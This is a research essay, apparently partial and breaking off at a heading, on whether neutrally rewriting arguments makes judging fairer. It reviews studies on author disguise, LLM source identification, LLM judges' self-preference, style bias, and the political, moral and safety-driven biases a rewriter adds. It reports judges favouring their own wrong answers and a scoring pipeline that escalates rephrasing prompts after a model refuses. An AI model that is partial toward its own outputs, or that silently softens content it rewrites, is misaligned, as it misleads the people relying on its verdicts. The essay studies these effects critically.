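If an author's only reason for rejecting a treasurer's figures is an insult to the treasurer, a rewriter told to delete insults may delete the reason too. The rewrite should say that the figures are wrong because the treasurer is incompetent, so that the judge can see how bad the reason is.

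Severity is easier to control if it comes from the construction of the argument and not from someone's opinion. Suppose the claim is that later start times help pupils across a city to sleep longer, and the city has 50 schools. One version could cite measurements from 40 of them, another from ten, and another from one. If the schools were chosen in the same way each time, the order of strength is clear before anyone rates the texts. The test could then go as follows:

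1. Write sound arguments on several questions, and make versions of each with a mild, moderate or severe flaw. Give some of the versions ornate prose and others plain prose.
2. Have the rewriter neutralise all of them, including the sound ones, without telling it about the flaws.
3. Have other people check whether each flaw is still in the text.
4. Give the originals to two panels of experts and the rewrites to a third. No expert should see two versions of the same argument.
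5. Ask the experts to find any flaws, rate how serious they are, and rank the arguments on each question.

Step 3 distinguishes repairing a flaw from hiding it. Suppose experts find 160 of 200 flaws in the originals (80%) but 130 in the rewrites. If the rewriter had repaired 25 flaws, 175 would remain, and the experts would have found 74% of those, so the rewriter may also have made some of the remaining flaws slightly harder to see. A rewriter could also introduce flaws. Experts would then raise more complaints about the sound arguments.

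The second panel on the originals shows how much experts disagree when they read the same texts. If those two panels agree on 75% of rankings, it would be unfair to expect the third panel to match them on 95%. The goal should be agreement with the built-in order of severity rather than with the originals' rankings, because ornate prose may have misled the experts who read the originals. A successful rewriter would bring the rankings of the ornate arguments closer to that order without changing the rankings of the plain ones.

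The panels should rank arguments on logic separately from persuasiveness. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has models compare pairs of arguments on one dimension at a time (logical, rhetorical or dialectical), and experts could use similar questions.

A smaller version of the test could start with arguments whose evidence is too weak for their conclusions. Stab and Gurevych, in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, found that annotators substantially agreed on whether an argument's premises were sufficient, and they published the labelled arguments. Researchers could rewrite those arguments in a neutral register and check whether new annotators give them the same labels. This would show how often a rewriter makes an insufficient argument look sufficient, though it would not measure severity.

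## Does rewriting hide the author, and is the judge fairer for it?

A rewriter can preserve an argument's content and strength and still leave clues about who wrote it. A reviewer may recognise a rival's favourite examples, and a model judge may recognise its own phrasing.

### Early work on disguising authors

Stylometry means identifying authors by measurable habits, such as the length of their sentences and how often they use common words. Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt studied ways to defeat it in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012). When they asked people with no training in the subject to write in a disguised style, the identification programs did no better than guessing. Machine translation of existing passages hid their authors much less well. But the people in the study wrote new passages, while a rewriter has to keep what someone else has already said.

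PAN, a series of shared tasks in which research teams test programs on the same texts, added authorship obfuscation in 2016. Its organisers asked whether a program hid the author, kept the meaning and produced readable text. A program can easily meet some of these criteria by ignoring the others. One that returned every text unchanged would keep the meaning and readability, and one that replaced every text with the same sentence would hide every author. Neutral rewriting has to meet all three criteria and also give the competing arguments the same style.

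### Can a program still identify the source?

Language models have recognisable habits too. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and trained a classifier to identify which model had written each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time. After GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers, classifiers still identified the original model 91.4% of the time.

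Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, got a very different result with passages about financial risk written by seven models. A classifier based on word frequencies identified the source of 98.7% of the original passages but only 53.1% of the paraphrases.

| | Sun and colleagues | Armstrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible sources | 5 models | 7 models |
| Accuracy from guessing | 20% | about 14% |
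| Text the classifier learned from | Rewrites of the same kind | Originals only |
| Accuracy on originals | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| After translation | 91.8% (into Chinese) | 96.7% (into another language and back) |
| After paraphrase | 91.4% | 53.1% |
| After summarising | 58.1% | not tested |
| After a rewrite meant to evade detection | not tested | 46.9% |
| After a rewrite in the style of company reports | not tested | 29.0% |

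The third row probably explains most of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of rewrite, so it could learn whatever cues the rewriting had left. Armstrong's classifier was trained only on original passages, so it could use only the cues it had learned from those. When Armstrong trained a similar classifier, based on short strings of letters, on both original and rewritten passages, its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 99.8% on paraphrases and from 49.0% to 99.3% on passages in the style of company reports. The rewriting had therefore changed the cues without removing them.

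Which result is the better guide depends on the judge. Someone who reads two rewritten arguments once, without knowing how the rewriter tends to change a text, is closer to Armstrong's original classifier. An editor who reads hundreds of rewrites from the same program, and later learns who wrote the originals, could learn to identify authors despite the rewriting. Keeping the authors' names secret after the verdict too would slow this learning.

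A judge may also misidentify the author. Armstrong tested a classifier that could decline to answer when it was unsure. It declined after most paraphrases, but after rewriting in the style of company reports, it gave a single wrong answer for 41% of passages, and for 86% of those from one model. A judge who wrongly believes a rival wrote an argument could treat it as unfairly as if the rival had written it.

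Armstrong also found that classifiers could distinguish machine text from human text almost perfectly after every kind of rewrite. This is weak evidence about neutral rewriting. The human texts were paragraphs from company reports and the machine texts were summaries, so the classifiers may have been distinguishing extracts from summaries. Armstrong also rewrote only the machine texts.

### Content as a clue

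Sun and colleagues conclude that the meaning of an answer helps to reveal its source. A classifier's accuracy stayed above 90% when they translated the answers into Chinese, which replaces nearly all of the English words. Word choice clearly matters too, since accuracy was still 88.9% when they put the words of each answer in random order.

Some of the clues to authorship that survived rewriting may have been in the layout. When the researchers kept only markdown formatting and replaced everything else with a placeholder, a classifier identified the source 73.1% of the time. Headings and bullet points, which swayed most of Soumik's model judges, can therefore also reveal who wrote a text. A neutral rewriter can remove them without changing the argument.

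A rewriter has to keep the reasons in an argument, even when they reveal its author. Suppose a doctor cites the same hospital survey every time she argues against presumed consent. The rewriter has to keep the survey because her case depends on it, and any colleague who has heard her speak will know the argument is hers. In the study by Sun and colleagues, summaries hid the source better than paraphrases did, probably in part because they left out such details. A faithful rewrite keeps these details because the judge should have them, so it will often hide the author less well than an unfaithful one.

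### Signs of a writer's first language

A judge may be biased even without knowing the author's name. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of language models as peer reviewers, cites evidence that a writer's proficiency in the language can influence human reviewers. Rewriting could make such reviews fairer if it hid the writer's native language, even when other clues to the author's identity remained.

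Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tested whether rewriting hides an author's first language (L1). They trained two classifiers on 1,600 abstracts of scientific papers by authors from eight language groups, with American and British English as separate groups. They had language models rewrite other abstracts using three prompts, which ranged from light proofreading to fully improving fluency. The table shows the average F1 score, from 0 to 1, on papers published in or before 2015.

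| Classifier | Originals | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by another model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.726 | 0.462 | 0.372 (Gemma 3) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.715 | 0.528 | 0.569 (Qwen3) |

Guessing would score about 0.125, so the rewrites still contained a good deal of information about the authors' first languages. These scores include light proofreading, which changes a text much less than neutral rewriting does. But the classifiers had learned only from originals, so training them on rewrites might have raised their scores, as it did in Armstrong's study. The labels are also uncertain because Utami and Sasano estimated each author's language from names and affiliations, which would misclassify someone with a Chinese name who grew up in the United States.

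Rewriting hid some groups of authors better than others. Before GPT-4o rewrote the older abstracts, the Qwen classifier recognised 56% of the British ones, and afterwards only 11%. The share of American abstracts it recognised rose from 70% to 77%, but it also mislabelled many more of the others as American. Utami and Sasano suggest that writing tools push texts towards American English. That would be acceptable for blind judging if every text ended up sounding American, but the classifier still recognised 53% of the Chinese abstracts, and when it labelled a rewrite as Chinese, it was right 92% of the time. A judge with the classifier's skill and a prejudice against Chinese authors could still discriminate against many of them.

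### An experiment on self-preference

These studies measure how well a program can identify an author, but they don't show whether hiding the author makes a judge fairer. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, can be used to test this because the judge is one of the authors. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles. People had already established the right answers, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong to prefer its own answer.

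Five models took part: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Each model read a passage of around 4,200 words, chose one of four options and gave a short reason.
2. Mahbub and Feng paired the models' answers and kept the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.
3. Each model judged the pairs, seeing the passage, the question and both answers without labels.
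4. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

Self-preference counted as harmful when a judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one. The larger models were more accurate judges overall, but their accuracy fell further when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 judged itself the winner in 73% of its contests when it deserved to win 66%, while the weaker models gave themselves fewer wins than they deserved.

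Mahbub and Feng suspected that judges favoured their own answers because they recognised them as their own. In a separate prompt, they asked each judge which of two answers it had written. Across more than 6,600 harmful cases, the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference was 0.63. This supports their suspicion but doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A judge that can't tell which answer it wrote might claim the one it agrees with, and it would prefer that same answer when judging.

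### Replacing two words

A more direct test is to make the judge's own answer harder to recognise. Mahbub and Feng had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in that answer with synonyms. Self-recognition fell, and all five judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers. The researchers then repeated the test with four more judges.

| Judge | Right verdicts when its own answer was wrong | Own answers recognised | Change in overall accuracy |
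| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% | −0.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% | +2.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% | +2.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% | +0.1 |

The improvement is consistent but small. Three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

Replacing words could also have worked by making the judge's own answer worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare the original and altered versions of 500 answers, and found no detectable difference in quality. The replacements also had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

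The table gives some reason to doubt that hiding the author explains the whole benefit of small edits. Mistral improved more than any of the other three models, although it hardly ever recognised its own answers to begin with. There is a similar case in a second experiment, on computer code, in which another model restyled the solutions of the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, without changing what they did. After the restyling, the judge's accuracy in comparing its own faulty solutions with correct ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 23% to 55%, but its self-recognition barely changed (13.6% to 14.3%).

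Reducing a judge's preference for its own answers can also make it less accurate, because those answers are sometimes right. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which had become better at rejecting its wrong answers but worse at accepting its right ones.

### When both answers have the judge's style

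After this very light edit of two words, Mahbub and Feng tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers would look like the judge's own work. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both self-recognition and harmful self-preference increased.

Their explanation is that a judge can favour an answer for its style or because the judge agrees with it. Once the styles match, only agreement can separate the answers, and the judge agrees with its own answer because it chose that answer in the first place.

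This explains why self-preference persisted after the paraphrase, but not why it grew. Suppose a familiar style gives an answer an advantage of f, and agreement with the judge gives it an advantage of b. The judge's own answer then leads by f + b. After the paraphrase, both answers have the familiar style, so the lead should shrink to b. For self-preference to grow, agreement must count for more when the styles match, or the paraphrase must have made the competitor's answer worse.

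The second possibility deserves more attention because, in the harmful cases, the judge was paraphrasing a correct answer that it disagreed with and could have weakened the reasoning. The quality checks that Mahbub and Feng describe concern the two-word replacements. Similar checks on the paraphrases would show whether the competitor still had a fair chance.

In a further experiment, Mahbub and Feng had the judge write a reason for the competitor's option and the competitor write one for the judge's option. The three larger models became more likely to choose the competitor's correct option when the reason for it was in their own words, which suggests that style can outweigh agreement. The two smaller models became less likely to choose it, and their accuracy fell. But the judge's reasons may have been better than the competitor's, so the larger models may have been responding to more than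 style.

None of this tests neutral rewriting directly. A neutral rewriter would be a third party that rewrites both answers. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase only one, which moved it towards the judge's own style, and they acknowledge that they did not explore changing both. *Fairness or Fluency?* comes closer because GPT-4.1 rewrote both answers, but it also gave them the judge's own style. Rewriting both in a third style would remove the advantage of familiarity, but on Mahbub and Feng's account, the judge would still favour the answer it agrees with.

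That advantage is likely to matter at least as much for arguments as for reading questions. A model that would argue for presumed consent may find Ruth's reasons more convincing than Martin's in any register, even if it wrote neither text. A judge needs beliefs about hospitals and donors to assess the premises, so removing all influence of belief isn't a sensible goal. Mahbub and Feng suggest aiming instead to stop judges from relying too heavily on what they already believe. They also recommend not letting a model judge its own answers and, where possible, taking a majority vote of several judges. Both measures are compatible with neutral rewriting, and keeping a model from judging its own answers is simpler than any attempt to disguise them.

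### How much of this is really self-preference?

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may just be bad at the question. It failed to find the right answer when it was asked to, so it might also fail to recognise it when another model provides it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* separates the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge then compares this with the same right answer as before. The measure of self-preference is

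p(votes for its own wrong answer) − p(votes for another model's wrong answer)

If a judge gives its own wrong answers 35% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 35%, it has a problem with the questions and not with itself. The study applied this correction to several earlier experiments. On Mahbub and Feng's QuALITY setup, it tested three of their five judges:

| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answers | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
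| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |

The two small models voted for other models' mistakes more readily than for their own. Only Llama 4 Scout kept a statistically significant self-preference, and it was less than a fifth of the original figure.

This result contradicts Mahbub and Feng less than it seems to. They reported harmful self-preference only in their three larger models, Scout, Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, and the re-examination tested only Scout of the three on these questions. But the correction does make the problem look smaller. A reader who saw only Scout's 35.3% would greatly overestimate how much fairer the judge could become if it no longer recognised its own answers.

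The correction also exposes a weakness in one of Mahbub and Feng's controls. They showed that replacing two words in an answer affects the judge that wrote it more than it affects another judge. But in the harmful cases, the first judge had got the question wrong, while the other may have got it right, which could make the other judge's verdict less sensitive to the change. The re-examination's main results don't include separate figures for reworded answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain after the correction.

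Across all the experiments, which include mathematics, code, translation and summaries, the study concludes that only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds the baseline. Results varied widely, however. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B's self-preference exceeded the baseline by 23.3 points. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own by 22.8 points. The abstract and conclusion also seem to describe the remaining 89.6% differently, so the figures for individual judges are more useful than the overall one.

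In one check, the researchers used only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The judge should then agree equally with its own answer and the replacement. If self-preference came only from agreeing with the chosen option, the excess should disappear. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. This suggests that something else about a judge's own answers contributes to self-preference, such as their wording or the particular reasons they give. Neutral rewriting could replace the wording but would have to keep the reasons.

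### Measuring whether rewriting helps

The correction above needs questions with right answers, which most arguments don't have. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) instead uses pairs of answers of equal quality. It counts how often a judge chooses its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracts how often the judge chooses a designated answer in both orders when other models wrote both answers. The subtraction is meant to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers.

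*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, measures self-preference by comparing how a model ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. If the outside judges give the answer an average rank of 3.0 and the model gives it 2.2, the self-preference is 0.8. A model that writes excellent answers doesn't look biased for ranking them highly, because the outside judges will rank them highly too.

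This second method could test neutral rewriting on arguments. Several models would each write an argument on the same question, and every model would rank all of them, first as originals and then as neutral rewrites by a model that was neither an author nor a judge. If the average difference in rank fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the rewriting would have removed part of the self-preference. Some mistakes by the rewriter would not affect this comparison, because the author and the outside judges would all rank the same damaged argument, and an equal drop in their rankings would leave the difference unchanged.

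### Telling the judge about the style

One could describe an argument's style to the judge and ask the judge to allow for it, instead of removing the style. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tried this on scientific research proposals. They had DeepSeek-V3 write versions of 600 ideas from published papers. Some versions changed only the style, for example by making the idea sound grander or more original. Others changed the substance by removing support, adding a logical flaw or adding information.

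They then trained a small model to read a proposal and write a note for the judge. The note identifies the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral prose, and gives an instruction, such as not to reward elaborate wording. The judge still reads the original text. The researchers compared this with prompting the judge to consider the influence of style, and with notes from a strong language model that had no special training.

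The table gives averages for four general-purpose judges. The style effect is the average difference in score between a version with a distinctive style and an ordinary paraphrase. (The published formula also includes the score of a plain version, which cancels out.) The other columns show how often the judge gave the better idea a strictly higher score.

| Help for the judge | Style effect | Better idea won | Plain, strong idea beat a weak one in persuasive prose |
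| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.566 | 50% | 55% |
| Prompt to consider style | 0.581 | 55% | 57% |
| Notes from an untrained model | 0.999 | 56% | 85% |
| Notes from the trained model | 0.501 | 76% | 90% |

Telling the judge to think about style made almost no difference on average, and with the smallest judge, Qwen3.5-4B, it made all three results worse. Judges that read the untrained model's notes usually preferred the plain, strong idea to the showy, weak one, but style changed their scores far more than before. The notes seem to have led judges to overcorrect, and they may have penalised ornate prose whether or not the idea was good.

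The trained model's notes worked best, mainly because they helped judges recognise substance. The average style effect fell only from 0.566 to 0.501, and for Qwen3.5-27B it rose from about 0.28 to 0.51. Even so, that judge chose the better idea 88% of the time with the notes and 46% without them. Ji and colleagues also report that rankings remained unstable. A flawed version of an idea should fall in the rankings, but changes of style alone still moved ideas up and down.

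A judge can be little affected by style and still fail to recognise better ideas. OpenReviewer, a specialised judge trained to review papers, had a style effect of only 0.078 when it also received background literature from the idea's field. But it never gave the better idea a higher score, apparently because it gave nearly every version the same score. Neutral rewriting could also remove the effect of style and still make the verdicts worthless, if it left every argument so bland that the judge couldn't tell a good one from a bad one.

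Some of the style effect may also be legitimate. A judge who marks down a proposal for claiming certainty without evidence is doing the job properly, but Ji and colleagues count greater certainty as a change of style. Two human annotators checked 240 of the rewrites meant to change only the style and found that 92.5% preserved the scientific substance. The figure was 87.5% for the version that combined grand claims, originality and practical promise.

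Describing the style instead of rewriting lets the judge read the author's own words, so no rewriter can drop a "probably" or repair a gap in the argument. But it leaves every source cue in the text. Telling a judge that an argument is wordy won't hide its author, and might even help the judge recognise them. Describing the style is therefore better suited to cases where the judge already knows who wrote the arguments, or where authorship doesn't matter.

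Ji and colleagues did not compare their notes with neutral rewriting, although they had most of the materials. One of their 15 versions of each idea was plain, with the rhetoric removed, and the annotators found that 95% of a sample of 40 kept the substance. Having judges score the plain versions of strong and weak ideas without notes, and ornate versions of the same ideas with notes, would show which method makes the better idea easier to recognise.

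## What biases does the rewriting model add?

A model that rewrites an argument replaces the author's habits with its own. Its biases come from its usual wording, its political and moral tendencies, and safety training that steers it away from some subjects. These biases distort a verdict most when they change one argument more than the other.

A model can apply the same rule to both arguments and still change them unequally. Suppose the author of argument A is 90% sure of her conclusion, the author of B is 60% sure of his, and the model's prose usually sounds about 60% sure. Let x be the confidence in the original, h the model's usual level, and k the share of the distance between them that rewriting covers. Rewriting then changes the text by

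k(h − x)

If k is 0.5, A's confidence drops from 90% to 75% and B's stays at 60%. This change would be useful if x measured how ornate the prose was, but when x measures confidence, it is an error that affects only A.

### Models differ about what is neutral

Wikipedia requires its articles to have a neutral point of view, and its editors have corrected thousands of sentences that broke this rule. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) used these corrections to test models from early 2024. In the first test, three models labeled sentences as biased or neutral. Half the sentences were biased, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models averaged 58%, and giving them Wikipedia's definition of neutrality made no significant difference.

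The models also erred in different directions. Without examples to follow, GPT-3.5 labelled 83% of the sentences biased. Mistral-Medium labelled too few biased, and GPT-4's errors were balanced between the two. All three had the same sentences and prompts, so the differences came from the models. A rewriter with GPT-3.5's standard would probably change a lot of harmless prose, while one with Mistral-Medium's would leave loaded words in place.

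Either standard could affect one argument more than another, because the models relied heavily on strongly subjective words to identify bias. GPT-4 marked one sentence as biased for calling Barack Obama a hypocrite, although the sentence only reported that an advertisement had called him one. Suppose Martin complained that a minister had called opponents of presumed consent selfish. A rewriter that deleted "selfish" as loaded language would also delete the insult he was complaining about.

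In the second test, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased sentences under four sets of instructions. On average, it removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Editors' removals that GPT-4 also made | GPT-4's removals that editors also made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite | 77% | 37% |
| Rewrite, changing only what is necessary | 67% | 47% |
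| Criticise the sentence, then rewrite it | 89% | 29% |
| Criticise, then rewrite, changing only what is necessary | 82% | 36% |

Asking GPT-4 for fewer changes helped, but even in the best case the editors had kept more than half of the words it removed. Asking it for criticism first made it change more, so a neutral rewriter should probably skip that step.

GPT-4 also added more words than it removed (8.0 added and 5.8 removed per sentence, not counting common words such as "the"), while the editors removed more than they added (2.4 removed and 1.4 added). A judge would mistake GPT-4's additions for the author's words.

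The editors' versions are an imperfect standard. One sentence said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, and an editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" under one set of instructions and "provides services" under another. Ashkinaze and colleagues reasonably regard both as closer to Wikipedia's policy.

In an argument for funding the clinic, however, both would be serious errors. "Claims to treat" turns the author's premise into a report of what the clinic says about itself, and "provides services" removes the premise. An argument against funding the clinic wouldn't rely on that premise, so these errors would weaken only the argument for funding it.

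### Readers can approve of an unfaithful rewrite

Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked 147 American crowdworkers to compare GPT-4's versions with the editors'. The crowdworkers saw the original sentence and both revisions, but not who had written which. They chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time. They also found it more fluent in 65% of comparisons when GPT-4 had rewritten the sentence directly, and in 57% when it had criticised the sentence first.

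This is good evidence that readers find such rewrites neutral, but weak evidence that the rewrites are faithful, because a rewriter can make a sentence more neutral by removing what the author was trying to say. For example, "provides services" is more neutral than "can treat". A reader could sensibly prefer it in an encyclopedia but might object to the change if the sentence were a premise in an argument.

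Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that edits to grammar and style also affected the crowdworkers' ratings. Crowdworkers may therefore have rated some edits as more neutral because the prose was smoother. In one case, the editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", while GPT-4 made many other changes.

The crowdworkers also judged whether each version added or removed information beyond what neutrality required. When GPT-4 had simply rewritten the sentence, they reported additions in 27% of its versions and removals in 41%, compared with 28% and 40% for the editors. Yet across all the instructions, GPT-4 changed more than three times as many words as the editors did. Perhaps most of the extra changes were harmless, or perhaps the crowdworkers didn't notice them or thought neutrality required them. Unlike a preference vote, a claim-by-claim comparison could distinguish between these explanations.

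The evaluators in the studies by Ziegenbein and colleagues also tended to prefer more heavily edited arguments, even when the edits preserved less of the original meaning. Anyone who chose a rewriting model based on evaluators' preferences could therefore end up with one that changes too much.

### Political lean in summaries

Political bias in a rewriter would be a clear case of differential error, since competing arguments often come from opposing political sides. Two large studies measured political bias in news summaries. Summarising requires choosing which material to keep, and bias from that choice may not carry over to neutral rewriting, which is supposed to keep everything.

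Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 news articles about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models summarised each article three times: once with no political instruction, once in favour of the Democrats and once in favour of the Republicans. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the ordinary summaries from each partisan set. Their index of political lean is

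accuracy against pro-Democratic summaries − accuracy against pro-Republican summaries

If a classifier was right 55% of the time in the first comparison and 58% in the second, the index would be −3 points. A negative index means the ordinary summaries were harder to distinguish from the pro-Democratic ones, and so presumably more like them.

The average was −2.83 points. The largest lean was −9.49, for Google's PaLM 2 on guns, while Vicuna averaged almost zero. These differences are modest, and the index can't separate a model's lean from that of the articles. If the articles leaned towards Democratic positions, a faithful summary would too.

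Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, dealt with this problem by having 13 openly available models summarize equal numbers of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. A classifier then estimated the political make-up of the summaries. A balanced result would be 0.33 for each group. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Left | Right | Centre |
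| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.251 | 0.656 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.392 | 0.540 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.541 | 0.394 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.483 | 0.475 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.266 | 0.511 | 0.223 |

Ten of the 13 models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning text. This makes it unsafe to assume that language models in general lean towards the Democrats, but it doesn't refute the 2024 result, because the models, articles and measures were all different. Qwen2.5's lean changed direction with size, so a test of one model may not apply to a larger one from the same family.

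The shortage of centrist text was more consistent, with shares between 0.041 and 0.223 across all 13 models. If paraphrases had the same fault, a moderate argument would lose more than a partisan one. But some of the shortage may come from the classifier. If it rarely labels any sentence centrist, even a faithful summary will seem to lack centrist material. A paraphraser may also make the opposite error, since GPT-5 mini made the claims in one sceptical student's essay on self-driving cars more moderate.

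When Huang and colleagues tried several prompts meant to reduce bias, the summaries from all three model families mentioned fewer of the people, places and organisations in the articles. A rewritten argument could likewise lose the name of the hospital whose figures support its conclusion.

### Political and moral wording

A paraphraser can keep every claim and still choose words that favour one side. El Baff, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT and a small version of Llama 2 to rewrite arguments from an online debate site. The original arguments had failed to change the minds of liberal or conservative readers. The prompts generally asked for a version that would work better on those readers, and some explicitly told the model to keep the content.

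In the published example, an opponent of abortion objects to "taking away an unborns life". The version for liberals describes "the termination of a potential life". "Potential" concedes much of what the author wanted to defend, since a potential life may not yet be a life. The example shows that a rewriter can keep an argument's stance and still weaken its main premise with one word, but it doesn't show what the model would do by default, because here it was writing for liberals.

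Rewriting seemed to help mainly with liberal readers, according to an automatic classifier. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average effectiveness score rose by 0.03 to 0.04 for liberals but mostly fell slightly for conservatives. If this effect were real, rewriting would make arguments more persuasive to a liberal judge and slightly less persuasive to a conservative one.

But the evidence for that is weak. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over effective and ineffective arguments, was only 0.6 out of 1, compared with just under 0.4 for guessing. When El Baff and colleagues asked three liberals and two conservatives to choose between the originals and the rewrites, both groups overwhelmingly preferred the rewrites. Five people are too few to settle this, but their answers don't support the idea that rewriting helps only with liberals.

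In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied ordinary rewriting, which is closer to paraphrasing an argument than summarising is. They took texts by people whose personal traits were known and trained classifiers to infer those traits from the wording. They then had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite the texts, with instructions such as "rephrase this" or "correct the grammar".

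The table shows how the classifiers' inferences shifted after GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much the values vary. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Inference about the author after rewriting | Effect size (d) |
| --- | --- |
| More likely to be a Democrat, even when the author was a Republican | 1.35 |
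| Older | 1.09 |
| Stronger moral concerns | 0.61 |
| Less empathetic, on most measures | 0.35 |

The shifts were similar for the other two models. Sourati and colleagues report that the core meaning survived, and 87% of the rewrites had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to their originals. But a high similarity score doesn't rule out changes like the one from "life" to "potential life".

The political shift does not necessarily harm blind judging. If both authors come to look like Democrats, a judge who dislikes Republicans is less able to tell which one to mark down. But the rewrite may have changed the Republican's wording more than the Democrat's. That would be harmful if it replaced a term that states part of the argument, but not if it only removed a party's favourite adjectives.

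The shift in apparent moral concern could also be uneven. Suppose one author defends a policy because it saves money and another because it fulfills a duty. If rewriting makes both arguments sound morally serious, the argument about money gains more, because the argument about duty already sounded that way. A judge who values moral seriousness would then see less difference between the two than there was in the originals.

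These are inferences by classifiers, and a human or model judge might not make them. The classifiers were trained only on original texts, so unfamiliar wording may have pushed them towards one answer whatever the rewriter did to the moral content. The three rewriting models are also old, so the size of the shifts is a poor guide to current models.

### Removing objectionable content

A model may also soften or delete material because its training discourages harmful content. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) contains an unusually clear example of an instruction to do this. In the study, models scored pairs of messages from the forum Change My View to predict which one had changed the original poster's mind. If the scores tied, or if a model failed to answer properly (for example, because it refused),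 the text was rephrased using another prompt and the model tried again.

The rephrasing prompts became stronger with each set of attempts:

| Attempt | Instruction |
| --- | --- |
| 1–5 | Keep the content but use different words |
| 6–10 | Strongly change the style |
| 11–15 | Be "neutral and respectful", and completely remove harmful, illegal or discriminatory content |
| 16 onwards | Write a new message with the same content, but with nothing sexual, harmful, illegal or discriminatory |

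The third instruction explicitly allows the model to change what the author said. The fourth may be impossible to follow, because the objectionable material can be the content. In a debate about whether a city should open supervised rooms for people who inject illegal drugs, a supporter might write, "Last year 31 people died after injecting heroin alone, and a nurse could have saved most of them." A model that removed everything about illegal activity might reduce this to "The city should improve its health services," but it would leave intact an opponent's argument that the rooms cost too much.

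This procedure makes sense for getting a score from a model that would otherwise refuse. In blind judging, it would introduce errors that affect competing messages differently. A refusal can cause one message to be rewritten while its competitor stays unchanged, and a message that provokes more refusals is rewritten with stronger prompts. The prompts show what instructions a cautious system might use, but not how much content the models removed.

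Ties are a separate problem. If two messages score equally and the model prefers one only after rephrasing, the result comes from the new wording. Labruna and colleagues had a reason to break ties because they needed a prediction for every pair, but someone judging arguments can accept that two are equally good.

Refusals can also remove an argument from consideration. In the experiment by El Baff and colleagues, Llama 2 failed to rewrite some toxic arguments. Insults don't show that the accompanying reasons are bad, and a rewriter that refuses abusive texts would fail on those with the most rhetoric to remove. The protocol should send both the refused text and the competing argument to another rewriter.

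A model can soften an argument without refusing to rewrite it. In the earlier work by Ziegenbein and colleagues, models that learned to make arguments appropriate sometimes replaced a firm position with a balanced one. This could erase the conclusion of an argument for an extreme position, though it would change a mild one little. To prevent this, a prompt for neutral rewriting should tell the model to state repugnant conclusions plainly, and to report a refusal instead of writing something milder without saying so.

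### A house style that the judge likes

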